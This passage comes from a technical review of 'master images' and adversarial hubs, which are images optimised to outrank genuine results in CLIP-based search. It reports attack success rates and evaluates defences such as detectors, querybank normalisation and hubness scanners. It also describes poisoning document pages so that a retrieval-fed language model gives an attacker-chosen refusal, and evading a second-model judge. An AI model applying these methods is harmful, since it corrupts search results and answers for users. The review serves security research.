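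Chowers and colleagues didn't test master images, and stability against noise is weak evidence about them because random noise seldom points in the most harmful direction, which is the one an attacker searches for. Their result on rankings is more relevant. A shift along Δ doesn't disturb the ranking of genuine images because they share one position along Δ, but a master image that has moved towards the texts doesn't share that position. The shift could therefore push the master image down the ranking while leaving the genuine images in order, at least until the attacker searches again.

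### Whether the gap is worth removing

Freiberger and colleagues conclude that developers should try to reduce modality gaps. For ordinary tasks, the evidence is mixed. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) compared 98 CLIP-type models and found that those with larger gaps performed slightly better at classification and retrieval. It attributes this to other differences between the models, such as size.

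Training a model to have a smaller gap seems to work better than shifting its embeddings afterwards. *It's Not a Modality Gap* reports that closing the gap in training improved most tasks, including classification. In *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024), models trained to have smaller gaps were better at image-text retrieval, but the size of the gap made no clear difference on a difficult test of questions about images. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reports that two attempts to narrow the gap after training worsened performance in some cases.

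*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) explains part of the disagreement by showing that different ways of removing the gap have different effects. In CLIP and SigLIP models, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text averages. Subtracting only the average offset along that direction lowered classification accuracy by 2.06 percentage points. Subtracting the full average from each modality, then rescaling the vectors to length 1, raised it by 2.47 points. Both methods greatly improved searches through mixed collections of images and texts. But in ordinary image-text retrieval, the setting that master images exploit, recall fell by 0.069 with the first method and 0.014 with the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. A defence that reduces the gap may therefore make image search less accurate, by an amount that depends on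 the method.

None of these studies tried to make master images for the altered models. Chen and colleagues adopt the modality-gap explanation, but they also don't test it on a model with a smaller gap.

The closest later test used ordinary attacks, which make CLIP mislabel one photo at a time. In *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) project each image embedding onto the main directions of the class texts. They then compare several random crops and flips of the image with several descriptions of each class, using optimal transport, a method for matching two sets with the least total mismatch. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 1.1% to 50.0% under a PGD attack, and from 62.1% to 62.8% on unaltered photos.

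The projection might not stop master images, because it relies on the attack having pushed the embedding away from the texts, whereas a master image moves towards them. And if the projection kept every direction of the class texts, it would multiply all of an image's scores by the same factor and couldn't change which class scores highest. Zhu and colleagues keep only the main directions, so the projection can have some effect, but the random crops may account for much of the gain. Cropping might weaken master images too, since blurring weakens them so much. But an attacker could prepare for this by including crops in the search, and Zhu and colleagues leave attacks tailored to the defence to future work.

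## Master images in retrieval systems, and ways to stop them

Freiberger and colleagues foresee three ways to misuse a master image in a searchable collection. A censor could make it outrank the genuine pictures for a list of unwanted topics. An advertiser could target other companies' brand names so that its own product comes up first. A saboteur could flood the results with unrecognisable images until the search is useless. The researchers point out that search engines collect pictures from the web automatically and that many sites accept uploads, so a master image would often enter the collection without anyone looking at it first.

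CLIPMasterPrints doesn't test any of this on a working search engine. It compares CLIP scores and infers that the image with the highest score would come first. That inference holds for a system that sorts by raw CLIP score, but a working search engine may also match keywords or re-rank the first results with another model.

### One hub among 5,000 photos

Zhang and colleagues ran a fuller retrieval test, using adversarial hubs. High-dimensional collections tend to contain a few items, called natural hubs, that happen to lie close to many queries. An adversarial hub is an item altered to have this property. The test collection had 5,000 photos from COCO, and the queries were their 25,000 captions. To make a hub, Zhang's group averaged the embeddings of 100 captions and used PGD to move a photo's embedding towards that average, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. They made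 100 hubs and added them to the collection one at a time.

With ImageBind as the model, the adversarial hub came first for 21,136 captions. The strongest natural hub came first for 102.

| | Top result | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct photo, no hub in the collection | 48.4% | 72.7% | 81.0% |
| Correct photo, hub added | 10.9% | 69.6% | 79.8% |
| The hub itself | 85.1% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

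The hub takes first place and pushes everything else down by one, so the correct photo is almost as likely as before to appear in the top ten. One image is therefore enough for product placement, but it can't censor a topic in a search that displays ten results. Freiberger and colleagues note that several master images could fill the top results. That would still take far fewer images than using ordinary adversarial images, which would have to be made separately for each prompt.

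CLIP did no better than ImageBind. In OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP, the hub ranked first for 84.4% of captions with a vision transformer as the image encoder and for 97.6% with a ResNet.

These hubs had an advantage because the 100 captions came from the same set as the test queries. When Zhang and colleagues took the captions from a collection of video descriptions instead, the hub came first for 35.8% of the COCO captions. The share fell to 10.6% with descriptions of sounds and to 4.8% with text from a collection of bird photos. So the attacker needs a fair idea of what people search for, though not the exact queries.

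### Attacks without access to the model

The figures so far are for attackers who have the model's weights. Zhang's group also made hubs using three of their four models and tested them on the fourth. The hubs ranked first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind and 76.2% on the transformer version of OpenCLIP, but for only 0.2% on AudioCLIP, which adds sound to CLIP, and 0.1% on the ResNet version of OpenCLIP. ImageBind is built on OpenCLIP's transformer, so in both successful cases the attacker had a model closely related to the target.

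They argue that this requirement offers weak protection because a few encoders dominate real systems. CLIP is still widely used. Shereen and colleagues recorded 7.2 million downloads of its large version in the month before 16 October 2025, more than four years after its release. But download counts don't measure how many search engines use it.

The score-based search described earlier did better on the two models that had resisted transferred hubs, reaching 4.6% and 5.0%, compared with 0.7% on the other two. It still raised the hub to a median rank between 42 and 121 among about 5,000 images, but people rarely scroll that far.

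The closest thing to a test on a real system used an example application from Pinecone, which sells a database for embeddings. Zhang and colleagues didn't know its exact model, so they made the hubs with a public version of CLIP. The hubs came first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. But the collection held only 200 bird photos, and the queries were photos too. Image search is harder to attack than text search. Even with full access to OpenCLIP's transformer version, the hub came first for only 4.1% of image queries. The Pinecone result is therefore weak evidence about text search, where master images are most effective.

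### Document pages that feed a language model

Shereen and colleagues attacked systems in which a language model answers queries using the page that the search returns, so a master image can affect the answers as well as the search results. They optimised one page image to come up for every query and also to make the language model refuse to answer. With CLIP as the search model, the image came first for nearly every query, and only 2% to 4% of queries still had a relevant page in first place. When the language model received only the altered page, it gave the refusal the attacker had chosen almost word for word in most combinations of models.

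In that test, ColPali and GME never ranked the page first, but it reached the top five for 5–6% of queries with ColPali and 13–19% with GME. In a second collection, made up of restaurant companies' sustainability reports, it ranked first for 71–73% of queries with CLIP, 4–5% with ColPali and none with GME.

ColPali and GME may resist the attack because their queries have no region of the embedding space to themselves, which could leave no point close to all of them. When Shereen's group plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, CLIP's queries and pages formed separate clusters, while those of ColPali and GME were mixed together. This fits the modality-gap explanation, but the models also differ in size and training, and a two-dimensional plot can misrepresent a high-dimensional space. ColPali's scoring method accounts for part of its resistance. It normally takes the best-matching part of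 the page for each part of the query, and when Shereen's group replaced the best match with an average, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 25%. This can't explain GME's resistance, because GME compares a single query vector with a single page vector, as CLIP does.

The universal attack failed when the attacker had no access to the models. Pages optimised on other models never reached the top five. When the attacker optimised a page against a group of models that included the target, the page came first for 7% of queries with CLIP and none with the others. Images that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced on request also failed as universal attacks. Gemini's images did come first every time with CLIP and GME when they targeted a single chosen question, but such images are closer to misleading documents than to master images. Shereen's group attribute their success to the text in the images.

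Despite these zeros, ColPali can be attacked with a single image. In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) attacked ColPali and another document model, DSE, in a collection of 1.2 million Wikipedia screenshots. They optimised one screenshot on about 30,000 questions and tested it on 3,610 others. With ColPali, it ranked first for 10.3% of the test questions and in the top ten for 26.4%. With DSE, the figures were 11.8% and 41.9%.

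The two studies are only loosely comparable. Zhuang's group ran 3,000 steps, compared with 250 for Shereen's group, set no tight limit on pixel changes, and didn't have to manipulate a language model as well. Both groups tested a collection of documents about AI, using slightly different versions of ColPali. The screenshot that Zhuang's group optimised on Wikipedia questions reached the top five for 12% of queries. This was about twice the rate in Shereen's test, even though Shereen's group had optimised its page on queries from that collection. So some of ColPali's apparent resistance came from the limits on the attack.

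### Recognising the images

Freiberger and colleagues tried to teach CLIP to reject master images. They trained it further on ImageNet and added two images to every batch, one of random noise and one master image, both labelled "off-manifold" instead of with a class name. The evolutionary search ran one round per training step, so the master image kept adapting to the changing model. Afterwards, the noise and the original master image scored well below genuine photos on the class labels, but a new search from scratch found an image that scored about as high as the average genuine photo. CLIP had apparently learned to recognise the kinds of image it saw in training, leaving much of the space outside natural images vulnerable to such searches.

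Their other approach doesn't change CLIP, but screens images before they enter the collection. They trained VGG19, an older image classifier, to spot the artefacts that PGD leaves. Half of the dataset's 80,000 images were master images, and the other half were the original photos used to make them. The detector classified 99.01% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

That figure comes from a narrow test, in which all the master images were made with the same procedure, 25 target classes and small version of CLIP, and only 100 search steps. The paper doesn't report tests on SGD or LVE images, or on PGD images made with other settings. Even a 1% error rate would cause many false alarms when nearly all images are harmless. If the errors were split evenly between missed attacks and false alarms, a million genuine photos would produce about 9,900 false alarms.

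Chen and colleagues found a signal that requires no training. When they converted their optimised images to greyscale, the CLIP scores fell by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the original photos. The images made with SGD, PGD and LVE also lost much of their score. Their detector computes

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,s(x, c_i) - s(\text{Gray}(x), c_i)\,\big|$$

which is the average change in score over N prompts, and raises an alarm if both D(x) and its ratio to the original score exceed set thresholds.

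It reached 91%, but I would not carry that number over to master images.

The test images were photos from 25 ImageNet classes, each optimised to score higher on its own class name, so none of them had to match unrelated prompts. Chen's group also tuned the thresholds on the evaluation images, which tends to make results look better than they are. They acknowledge that the method may not work for every kind of attack, particularly when an altered image scores only slightly higher than the original.

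### Penalising items that match too many queries

A master image can also give itself away by its behaviour, since it comes up for queries that have nothing in common. Querybank normalisation, which other researchers designed for natural hubs, uses this. The system keeps a bank of typical queries and notes which items come first for at least one of them. If such an item also comes first for a user's query, the system replaces the score s of each item j with

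$$\eta_j = \frac{\exp(\beta s_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\beta p_{jk})}$$

where p with the indices j and k is the item's score on bank query k, and β sets the strength of the correction. An item that scores high on many bank queries has a large denominator and drops down the ranking.

Suppose β is 20 and the bank has three queries, one of which resembles the user's query. The correct photo scores 0.30 on the user's query and on the similar bank query, and 0.10 on the other two bank queries. Its normalised score is 0.96. A hub that scores 0.39 on every query has a normalised score of 0.33, so it ranks below the photo. But a hub that scores 0.39 on the user's query and the similar bank query, and 0.10 on the other two, has a normalised score of 0.99 and still ranks above the photo.

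Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on COCO. They made topic-specific hubs by targeting either a cluster of captions with related meanings or all captions that contain a certain word.

| Hub | Top result for targeted captions, no defence | With querybank normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 85.1% | 0% |
| Cluster of related captions | 100% | 95.3% |
| Captions with a certain word | 28.6% | 22.9% |

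The defence works very well against universal hubs. The correct photo came first for 49.7% of captions, slightly more than in the clean collection without the defence, because the correction also demotes natural hubs. The defence also confined cluster hubs to their topic, cutting the share of all captions for which they came first from 8.6% to 0.1%. However, an attacker who wants product placement may only need the hub to appear in searches on that topic.

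The method's other drawback is the work it requires. The bank has to represent what users might ask, and the system has to redo the calculations whenever the collection changes. If it does so only at intervals, a new hub goes uncorrected until the next update. A variant more than 100 times faster let universal hubs into the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% for the full method.

In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) use similar evidence to find hubs and report them to a person. Their scanner runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the top 20 results. It then measures how far each count is above the median, and whether the queries that retrieved the item come from many unrelated clusters. They planted ten universal hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images. The scanner ranked nine of the ten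 among its ten most suspicious items, and all ten among its 20 most suspicious.

The scanner again had trouble with topic-specific hubs. When the collection also contained 15 harmless universal hubs, these filled the alert list and the scanner reported none of the ten topic hubs. A scan limited to queries on the targeted topic found all ten. An operator who doesn't know which topic is targeted would have to scan every topic separately and review a list of alerts for each.

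Habler and colleagues optimised the planted hubs directly as embeddings, without making images that produce them. A real image usually can't get as close to the queries, so it might stand out less, although a hub that comes first for 85% of captions should still be conspicuous. They also simplified by taking the sample queries from the collection's own items. For image collections, the scan therefore measured how often a hub comes up in searches by image, but master images mainly target searches by text. The tool can also use real queries if an operator has them.

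### Attackers who know the defence

Neither the VGG19 detector nor the greyscale check has been tested against an attacker who tries to evade it. Chen and colleagues argue that evasion would be hard because an image would have to keep a high score while depending less on colour, but they didn't test this. Zhang's group didn't account for querybank normalisation when they made their hubs, and they expect that an attacker who did would do better against the faster variant. Habler's group leave such attackers to future work.

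Where researchers did run this test, the defence lost much or all of its effect. This happened to both retraining with the off-manifold label and the embedding shift from the previous section. The table lists two more such defences, which Shereen and colleagues tried on document search.

| Defence | Measure of the attack's success | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
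| Retrieving five pages instead of one (CLIP) | Similarity of the reply to the attacker's refusal, where 1 is identical | −0.02 | 0.54 |
| A second model judges the retrieved page (all search models) | Altered pages that the judge accepts as relevant | 2% | 100% |

Ordinary image processing held up somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues tried JPEG compression, blurring, flips and colour changes. Hubs made to survive this processing came first for 24.6% of captions on ImageBind, well below the usual 85.1% but still far more than any natural hub. The processing also made the correct photo come first 14.1% less often on average, even without an attack.

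The judge in the table was Qwen2.5, a small model that can read images. An attack optimised against the other two judges that Shereen's group tested gained nothing against Qwen2.5, so a judge can still help if the attacker doesn't know which model it is. A judge could also check whether each picture in an ordinary image search fits the query, but the system would then have to run a second, larger model on every result it displays.
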